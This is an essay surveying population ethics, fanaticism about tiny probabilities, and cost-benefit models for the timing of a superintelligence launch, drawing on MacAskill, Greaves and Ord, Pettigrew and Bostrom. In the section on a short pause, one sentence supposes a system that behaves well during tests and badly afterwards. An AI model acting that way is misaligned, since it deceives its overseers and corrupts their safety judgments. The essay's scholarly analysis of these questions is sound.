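In April 2026 MacAskill proposed a new theory, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in Forethought's *The Saturation View*. The paper begins with a problem that philosophers had largely ignored. Suppose a future civilization finds the kind of digital mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of energy, and makes identical copies until the energy runs out. On the total view, no other use of that energy would be better. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem and argues that nearly every existing theory shares it.

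The argument starts from a world containing a huge variety of excellent lives. Raising everyone to the level of the best-off person would make nearly everybody better off and nobody worse off. Wellbeing levels would then be the same as in a world made up entirely of copies of that person. If only wellbeing levels matter, the world of copies is better than the original, varied world. MacAskill thinks this conclusion is wrong. He argues that someone who could live for an immense time would not choose to relive one perfect experience forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored.

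The Saturation View places every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own part of the map and a small area around it, and better experiences give more light. But the brightness at any point levels off as wellbeing is added there. In the simplest version, *x* units of wellbeing at a point produce a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1), so one unit gives 0.5, three give 0.75, and no amount reaches 1. Suffering lights a separate map in the same way. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map of good experiences minus that of the map of suffering.

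MacAskill's toy version uses a three-by-three grid. Strong experiences belong to the eight outer squares and also light neighboring squares, while barely good experiences light only the central square. Endless copies of one wonderful experience can light at most six squares, so their value stays below 6, whereas the value of a varied world can approach 9. Barely good experiences can never be worth more than 1, however many there are, so the toy theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also blocks the second step of the Mere Addition Paradox, because moving everyone to a wellbeing of 2 destroys the variety that the happiest people contributed, even though it makes everyone equal and raises the total. MacAskill accepts both steps only where variety stays the same.

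On a realistic map, with at least trillions of trillions of squares, ordinary populations would be far below the limit. Their values would add up almost as they do on the total view, so avoiding extinction in the small example would still be worth about 50,200. If the population were already astronomically large, though, filling another galaxy with the same kinds of life would add very little. The limit on total value also keeps tiny chances of enormous futures from dominating every decision.

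A drawback of this limit is that the value of a new life can depend on whether similar lives exist elsewhere. Tobias Häberli objected in a comment on MacAskill's online summary of the view that a deep and happy life might add almost nothing because distant aliens, whom we could never detect, had already had similar ones. MacAskill replies in the essay that this would rarely happen because each experience covers so little of the map. He thinks that if perfect replicas of ancient Egypt had already existed trillions of times, it would be reasonable to prefer creating something new. But Häberli points out that the Repugnant Conclusion also arises only with enormous populations, so rarity is a weak defense.

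The result is worse for suffering. In the toy formula, one unit of a particular kind of agony lowers the value of an otherwise empty world by 0.5. If 99 units of the same agony already exist, another lowers it by only about 0.0001, even though the new victim suffers just as much. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering" and regards very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the view. He could let suffering add up without limit, but then enough slightly bad lives would be worse than any given amount of extreme suffering, and a tiny chance of creating them could outweigh an otherwise certain utopia. He argues that any theory that maximizes expected value and limits how bad things can get will have some version of the cheap suffering problem.

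Some readers rejected the starting point. Paolo Lammens suggested that people imagine being bored in a uniform world and so count the value of variety twice, once in the wellbeing figures and again on top of them. Another reader noted that variety in torture seems not to matter and suspected that we like variety simply because we usually enjoy it. MacAskill's intuition is that a hell with many kinds of torture is worse than a uniform one, though he says this is less clear than the happy case.

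Lammens's stronger objection was that barely good experiences could be just as varied as wonderful ones, whereas MacAskill assumes they cover only a small part of the range of possible experiences. MacAskill acknowledges that he made this assumption partly because it gives plausible results, but he also argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. That reply is fairly convincing for single experiences but not for whole lives, since a life could contain every kind of joy and almost as much misery. MacAskill therefore prefers to count experiences rather than lives, and accepts that a vast population of such "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a smaller population of wonderful ones.

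### Deciding without knowing which theory is true

Every theory has unattractive implications, so it would be unreasonable to be certain of any one theory. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), examine what follows if we treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, multiplying the value each theory gives an option by our confidence in that theory.

Suppose that the ten can avoid the catastrophe only through hardship that leaves each of them with 40 points, compared with 60 if they die early. On a simple person-affecting view, the hardship is a loss of 200 points. On the total view, it is a gain of 49,800. Someone who divides their confidence between these two views should then favor the hardship if they give the total view more than 0.4%. With a larger future, even less confidence would be enough.

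Greaves and Ord also consider a more realistic case in which seven billion people are born each century for the next million years, and the present generation can reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so about 1% confidence in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice. They think a fair-minded person should have at least that much. If the person also has some confidence in critical-level views, the calculation works as if there were a single critical level, averaged across those views and the total view. A high enough average would count against a large but mediocre future.

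The usual objection is that theories have no common unit of value. Greaves and Ord assume that the two theories agree about the value of helping an existing person and disagree only about who else counts, which seems natural for this pair. But someone could instead rescale the theories to give them equal influence, and then it is unclear whether the total view would prevail in practice.

Other critics think this conclusion is a reason to reject the method, because a theory should not control our decisions just because it claims that the most is at stake. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny degree of confidence that setting cats on fire is wonderful should not decide anything. But they think a 1% chance that the total view is right is more like the risk of a house fire, which sensible people insure against. Their method also leads to something very close to the Repugnant Conclusion for anyone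 with even the slightest confidence in the total view, and they accept that it is reasonable to reject the method for such reasons. One alternative is to act on the theory you find most plausible, but you could end up following a theory you have only 10% confidence in when all the others condemn the act.

The total view also dominates less easily if the alternatives include a strong form of the asymmetry, which Greaves and Ord don't consider. For the later generation with 100 bad lives, survival is worth −3,800 on the version where good lives cannot offset bad ones and +50,200 on the total view, so it takes about 7% confidence in the total view to favor survival. A larger future doesn't lower this figure if the proportion of bad lives stays the same, because the misery grows along with the happiness. For someone torn between these two theories, the size of the future therefore matters much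 less than the proportion of bad lives.

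## Whether very small chances of enormous value should decide

Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10¹⁶ future lives, the number in Bostrom's calculation for a billion years on Earth. Expected value favors the gamble:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10,000 lives.

The gamble's expected value is ten times that of the certain option, though the gamble will almost surely save nobody. If the certain option saved all 8 billion people now alive, expected value would still favor the gamble once the prize passed 8 × 10²¹ lives. Fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize always makes the gamble better, however good the certain outcome and however tiny the chance of winning. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept fanaticism. Giving up the total view doesn't help much. Wilkinson, in *In defence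 of fanaticism*, points out that even the average view has the same result, because one person could in principle live a blissful life of any length.

Some illustrations of the longtermist argument use even smaller probabilities than these. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. That donation yields about 9,000 expected years of life, compared with 630 from a donation to a malaria charity.

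### A paradox with three exits

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. Next he offers a hundred years, with the chance of success again cut by a thousandth. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten at almost no cost. After 50,000 swaps the ticket promises 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and leaves its owner dead by morning. (About 27,600 such swaps would turn the certain rescue of 1,000 people into a one-in-a-trillion chance of a far bigger one.)

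Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choices must do at least one of these things:

- accept fanaticism, which they call recklessness;
- be timid, which means that at some point it lets people refuse a slightly less likely prize however much bigger the prize becomes;
- deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. He admits that it is highly counterintuitive but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

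Wilkinson's most ingenious argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Suppose you prefer the certain rescue to the gamble, but are unsure how much happiness the Indus Valley contained, which neither option can change. If your uncertainty is wide enough, and leaves enough room for extreme possibilities, then for any total of wellbeing, the gamble gives the world a better chance of reaching it than the rescue does. It is hard to deny that this makes the gamble better. But Wilkinson finds it deeply irrational to switch to the gamble when you know that, if you spent years on archaeology and settled the question, you would go back to preferring the rescue whatever you had found.

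For the gamble above, the uncertainty would have to range over about 10¹⁵ lives, and no ancient civilization was nearly that large. But Wilkinson also cites Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has the same effect, at least for chances down to one in a billion.

Fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a big enough finite prize beats any certain good, also has strange results. It implies that a tiny chance of an infinite prize does too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and are right. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they were fanatical, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to research into infinite value forever.

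### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to keep very small chances of enormous value from deciding what we do is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. It gives a simple reason to refuse in Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises to use magic to give you an astronomical amount of happiness if you hand over your wallet.

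Monton argues that very small chances of enormous value should not decide what we do, because we only live once. Maximizing expected value works well over a long series of independent gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win from one-in-a-trillion gambles. Wilkinson replies that what matters morally is how the whole world goes, and that if enough people take such gambles, some will succeed. This reply seems weaker for superintelligence, because everyone is trying to influence the same event and their efforts may all fail together.

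Nicholas Smith argues that no rule for real decision-makers can require unlimited precision, so a rule that lets us ignore probabilities of zero must also let us ignore probabilities very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore probabilities below some threshold, then by the same reasoning we may ignore those below twice that threshold, then three times, and so on until we may ignore every probability.

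What should count as one outcome is also unclear. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, tail discounting, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. Its threshold still produces absurd results. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one good life that falls just above it. And if the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can still outweigh any certain good, given a large enough prize. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the idea leads either to nearly fanatical verdicts like this or to circular preferences.

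These objections are good against a theory of what is best, but ignoring very small chances is easier to defend as practical advice. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* observes that people can reason passably about chances of 1 in 10,000 but mostly get confused about chances of 1 in a billion.

### Risk aversion

Another possibility is to keep small probabilities but give extra weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who would rather see 49 new species for certain than take a 50% chance of seeing 100. That seems reasonable even if every new species would give her equal pleasure. Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows such preferences. In his version, someone moderately averse to risk takes the probability of doing at least a certain amount better and raises it to the power of 1.5, so a 50% chance of a gain counts as about 35%.

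This makes the gamble at the start of this section look terrible. A one-in-a-trillion chance counts as 10⁻¹⁸, so the prize of 10¹⁶ lives is worth a hundredth of a life. But a prize of 10²² lives would be worth 10,000 lives, which is more than the certain rescue. Risk aversion of this kind increases the prize needed for a tiny chance to outweigh a certain rescue, but it doesn't remove fanaticism.

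Risk aversion can favor extinction. Pettigrew supposes that a long, happy future has a probability of one in a million and a value of 10¹⁹, while a long, miserable one has a probability of one in a billion and a value of −10¹⁹. Early extinction has a probability of one in a thousand, and the most likely future is a middling one. A donation to a "Happy Future Fund" raises the probability of the happy future by three in ten billion. It also raises the probability of the miserable future by one in ten billion, because some of what lengthens the future will fail to improve it. Expected value favors donating. Under moderate risk aversion, however, the donation adds over 300 times as much weight to the miserable future as to the happy one, because small chances of the best outcome count for less and small chances of the worst count for more. Donating towards a painless end for humanity then ranks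 above both supporting the Fund and doing nothing. On Pettigrew's figures, even slight risk aversion (a power of 1.1) gives this result.

Pettigrew adds that people who are not risk-averse may have to choose as if they were. If three of eight roped climbers would refuse a dangerous pitch, he thinks the leader should turn back even though the other five would go on. Critics doubt that this reasoning applies to future people, whose existence depends on the choice.

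Many readers will conclude that something is wrong with the theory. In the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude. The result also depends on the assumption that working for a good future makes a terrible one more likely. Someone who shared his aversion to risk would have a strong reason to support work that made permanent tyranny or mass digital suffering less likely.

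### Putting a limit on value

Fanaticism also fails if there is a limit to how good a world can be, as theories such as the Saturation View hold. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people. Few of us would trade that world for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better world, however good.

The main drawback, as with the average view, is that the right choice depends on people we cannot affect. Suppose a world with *N* good lives has a value of *N* ÷ (*N* + 10¹²), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If there are no other lives, saving 1,000 people adds about 10⁻⁹ to the world's value and the gamble adds about 10⁻¹², so the certain rescue is a thousand times better. Now suppose that 10¹⁷ good lives exist in distant galaxies, or existed there long ago. Both options add far less than before, but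 the gamble is now about nine times better than the rescue, because the extra 10¹⁶ lives are a small addition to a huge total and the curve is almost straight over small additions. A limit on value may therefore make little practical difference if the universe is full of life.

For gambles with smaller prizes, the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived could determine which option is better in the same way. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could be trivial just because wonderful things once happened in remote galaxies.

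A limit on how valuable an outcome can be can also make people far too cautious. Suppose a coin toss gives you 10 billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. You could switch to a toss that gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If the value of 10 billion happy years is already close enough to the limit, the limit implies that you should refuse to switch.

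A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe in. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a hellish future ten times as large would be about ten times as bad. But if goodness has a limit and badness has none, the chance of a cosmic hell dominates the expected value. With about 10²² star systems within reach, a chance of slightly more than 1 in 10²² of turning them all to maximum suffering would make the expected value of humanity's survival negative.

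Believing in a limit also does not settle the question for someone who is unsure. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people handle moral uncertainty by the ordinary rules of expected utility, even slight confidence in a fanatical theory makes their overall preferences fanatical. Greaves and Ord use this method, and its critics can count this result against it.

### Whether AI risk is such a gamble

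Many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several percent or more, far above one in a trillion. But whether to work on preventing one depends on how much that work would change the chance, and the change may still be very small.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a $10 billion effort involving 10,000 researchers would cut that chance to 9%. The table divides the reduction in proportion to each contribution and counts only the 8 billion people now alive.

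| Contributor | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Government that funds a tenth of the effort | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| Laboratory that does a hundredth of the work | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| One of the 10,000 researchers | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Donor who gives $100 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |

The government's chance of success is not small enough to be troubling. The researcher's chance is small, but Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely insure and protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. Voting is similar. If the better party would be worth $100 to each of 50 million people, a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election is worth $5,000 to the public. Lewis argues that if people ought to dismiss such chances, voting for this reason would be irrational.

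Many versions of discounting would ignore a chance as small as the donor's. But if every contributor reasoned that way, nobody would fund or do the work, and together they would give up a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone. It seems more sensible to ask first whether the whole effort is worthwhile, and then whether one's own contribution is worth making. Petra Kosonen argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who discount small probabilities should still be longtermists.

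The comparison with voting has limits. A participant in the online discussion *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* objected that voters also help maintain democracy, whether or not they change the result. Past elections also give some idea of how often one vote is decisive, whereas the researcher's one-in-a-million figure comes from dividing a guess about the whole effort's effect among its contributors. If the effort sped up dangerous AI, each contributor would have helped cause the harm.

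The "speculative outcomes" objection is stronger when applied to the size of the prize. Surviving AI might not make an astronomically good future much more likely. Thorstad's point about later dangers implies this, and *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* also argues for it. Suppose that a civilization saved from AI has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing 10¹⁶ lives. The researcher's chance of securing that future is then one in a trillion, as in the opening gamble. This chance adds 10,000 expected lives to the 8,000 in the table, so someone who ignored it would lose just over half the expected benefit but still have a strong reason to support the work. If the prize were 10²⁴ lives, the same chance would add a trillion expected lives and account for almost all of the expected benefit.

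People who think a long future is fairly likely can avoid this problem. If its probability is 10%, the researcher's chance of securing 10¹⁶ lives would be one in ten million, which is harder to dismiss. Tarsney (2023) models how hard it is to influence the distant future and reaches a similarly divided conclusion. The case for longtermism looks robust for anyone willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous value, but on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on that willingness.

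## The interests of people alive now, and when to build superintelligence

Someone who gives no weight to future generations, and who won't act on tiny chances of enormous value, can still care whether AI kills the 8 billion people alive now. That concern supports spending a great deal on safety. It can also support building superintelligence soon, because nearly everyone alive now will otherwise die of old age, disease or accident within a century.

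### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. Economists estimate this price by asking people what they would pay to lower their own risk slightly, or by looking at how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. This total is called the "value of a statistical life". The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the low end of its range.

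In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next 100 years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

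They propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, stronger arms-control treaties and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. The disaster would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
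2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid everything now and the safety came only at the end, leaves $646 billion.

The measures pass the test even with the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate that US agencies use. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, the main value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

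AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total, since most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. This is a low bar, provided the work makes AI safer on balance.

Shulman and Thornley recommend this kind of analysis to longtermists as well. Governments that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. They might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would reject this. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis could win elections, and Shulman and Thornley think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. In their view, governments should spend only as much as the public is willing to pay on things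 that mainly help later generations, such as refuges for rebuilding civilization.

The claim that the two policies would be almost equally safe is harder to accept for superintelligence than for pandemics. Vaccines and wastewater monitoring cost living people little besides money. Slowing AI down might deprive them of cures, a loss that Shulman and Thornley count among the burdens of very cautious regulation. If a long delay turned out to be the best way to make superintelligence safe, a longtermist government would accept it, but a government guided by its citizens' own interests might not.

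### How much to spend and how much risk to run

The economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a value of about $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over twenty years, this is about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

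The 5% figure assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would support spending 0.5% of GDP. Jones also built a fuller model, and in most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even giving no weight to future generations.

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), considers a government choosing how long to run an AI that makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that the yearly risk is 1%, and that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, it is best to run the AI for 40 years. This carries a one-in-three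 chance of extinction, and people who survive end up about 55 times richer. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%.

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends the model to include economic growth that would happen without AI. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people would get richer anyway. Medical benefits strengthen it. Rich people have little use for more money, but they still don't want to die, so an AI that also prevents deaths can justify a much larger risk than one that only raises incomes.

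### When launching would lengthen lives

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the medical benefits central. He had argued in "Astronomical Waste" that even very long delays were worth accepting for small reductions in existential risk. In the newer paper, he counts only people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and no longer reaches that conclusion. He thinks building superintelligence is better compared to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than to Russian roulette, the common comparison.

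His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average. Success would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Failure would kill everyone at once. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

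(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below 97%.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. With a constant death rate, average remaining life is one divided by that rate. The choice is therefore between q₀/m₀ and (1 − *x*) × q₁/m₁, and launching is better when

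*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The threshold would rise to 98.6% if life after success were twice as good as life now, and fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life without improving its quality.

The 97% risk threshold marks only the point where launching immediately stops being better than never launching. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk. A patient who would choose dangerous surgery over certain death would still wait if a better surgeon were about to arrive.

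### How long to wait

Now suppose safety research steadily lowers *p*, the chance that a launch would kill everyone. Waiting another year has three effects, which we can measure as fractions of the long life that success would bring.

- A fraction m₀ of people die during the year. They would have had a 1 − *p* chance of the long life, so the loss is m₀(1 − *p*).
- People get to live the year itself, which is worth one 1,400th of the long life, or m₁.
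- The launch becomes safer by however much *p* falls.

Waiting therefore pays as long as

yearly fall in *p* > m₀(1 − *p*) − m₁.

Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5%. At a 20% risk, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 0.019, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling by at least about two percentage points a year. The table shows the best delay for different starting risks. A 10% yearly improvement means that the risk falls by a tenth of its current level, such as from 20% to 18%.

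| Yearly improvement in safety | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

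(Bostrom's paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader found the error and reported it in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.)

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very fast, a short delay is enough. If it hardly improves, people die while they wait and the risk barely falls.

The best delay depends heavily on the death rate, and 2.5% a year is too high for judging short delays. That figure gives the right average lifespan only if people die at the same rate at every age, but most deaths come in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, waiting is worthwhile at a 20% risk as long as the risk falls by about half a percentage point a year. If safety improves by 10% a year,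 the best delay is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

The table shows how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds several refinements one after another, assuming safety improves by 10% a year.

| Model | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% time discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And with life after success twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
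| And with diminishing returns to longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting gives less weight to a year of life the further away it is. The model counts the chance of dying separately, so the 3% rate reflects only impatience. With discounting, the 1,400 years count for only about 33 and the 40 years for about 18, so the threshold for launching now over never launching drops from 97% to 44%. Anyone who thinks it irrational to care less about a year of their life merely because it comes later can use the basic model, which gives shorter delays.

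Expecting a better life after success favors an earlier launch. It can also reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want a much better life to start sooner. But this only justifies so much haste, because the better that life would be, the more important it is to reach it. With 3% discounting and safety improving by 10% a year, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if life after success would be infinitely good.

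Diminishing returns on extra years of life make people more cautious. Few of us would toss a coin to decide between doubling our remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that we value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. Bostrom takes the size of this effect from health economics research, and it lengthens the best delay by a year or two in these cases.

Correcting the death rate matters less once the model includes discounting and better lives, because impatience is then the main reason not to wait. In the third row of the table, using a death rate of 0.75% instead of 2.5% changes the best delay at 20% risk from zero to about two and a half years. The case for short delays therefore depends partly on impatience, which is a weaker reason for risking everyone's life than saving people from death.

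### People with different stakes

The average hides a sharp conflict between people's interests. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that successful superintelligence is meant to bring, so under the basic rule she should want to wait as long as the risk is falling at all. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch at a 20% risk unless that risk is falling by about eight percentage points a year. People who are poor, ill or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than people who are comfortable.

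Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best delay before launching superintelligence, since the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. He considers one view that would lengthen the delay, which holds that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. A launch would then endanger the young, who have the most to lose, for little benefit to the old. Bostrom replies that old age seems to have limited value because it so often brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, most old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

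That is a good reply to the idea that life loses its value at 70, but it doesn't show that the interests of the old should settle the launch date for everyone. An 85-year-old and a 20-year-old would be subject to the same launch, and the 20-year-old could lose 60 years that she would probably have had without superintelligence.

### Fast development and a short pause

Bostrom thinks safety is more likely to improve in bursts than at the constant rate assumed so far. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the actual system before releasing it widely, and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst a "safety windfall". Progress later slows again as the easier problems run out.

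In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the risk is about 15.5% when AGI arrives. The best pause is then about nine months, which lowers the risk to about 9%.

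If people could also speed up development, the best policy in the model is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. The risk at launch is slightly higher, at about 10.5%, but the launch comes four and a half years earlier. The paper's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A year of safety research does more good once the AI exists, so it is better to reach that point quickly and pause there.

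The cases for hurrying and for pausing both depend on the windfall in safety, for which Bostrom offers plausible reasons but no data. If safety continued to improve by only 5% a year after AGI arrived, it would be best in this scenario not to pause at all. If the system were clever enough to behave well during tests and badly afterwards, researchers might wrongly conclude that safety had improved a lot.

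In a separate model with testing, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the system is and that it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best launch date then depends on the results, earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off on average in both cases, but only if the tests are run honestly and whoever is in charge acts on the results.

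If treatments for aging arrived without superintelligence, the best pause would be much longer. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50%, it lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate falls to its post-launch level once AGI exists. If weaker AI made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to build bioweapons, the best pause would be shorter.

A real pause could also go wrong. One that came too early might discredit later ones. A national ban might push the work into secret military programs or less careful countries, and a worldwide ban might require oppressive enforcement or become permanent. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his models.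 Two countries with nearly equal capabilities might still agree to halt large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors verify compliance.

### Whether superintelligence would bring long lives

Bostrom's case depends on superintelligence greatly extending people's lives, but it might extend them less than hoped or benefit only some people. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40. Launching now would still beat never launching at any risk of catastrophe below 77%. If the chance of long lives were 1%, the threshold would be 25%. Only very strong doubts about life extension would therefore make never launching the better choice, though milder doubts already make waiting more attractive.

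A more damaging objection is that superintelligence may not be the only route to long lives. One participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom modeled safety progress in detail but never estimated the chance of a medical breakthrough in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. Others suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. He thought there was a decent chance that cryonics already preserves people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for it and that research on aging has been slow. He added that civilization might collapse while people waited. These doubts are reasonable, but they leave the chance of a medical breakthrough unestimated, and less powerful AI might raise that chance by speeding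 up research.

The model also includes no outcome worse than death. Another commenter argued that an AI loyal to a few powerful people could trap everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in ten kept people alive for 1,400 years in a state as bad as success would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to 88%, and if every failure did, it would fall to 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

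### What living people want

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that existing people care about more than their own years of healthy life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and many want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for one's parents favours an earlier launch, and that AI might make the world easier to understand. He accepted that people's wish for humanity to survive belongs in a full analysis and said that he had left it for possible future work. He also said that he sees the paper's moral perspective as only one part of a more complicated view.

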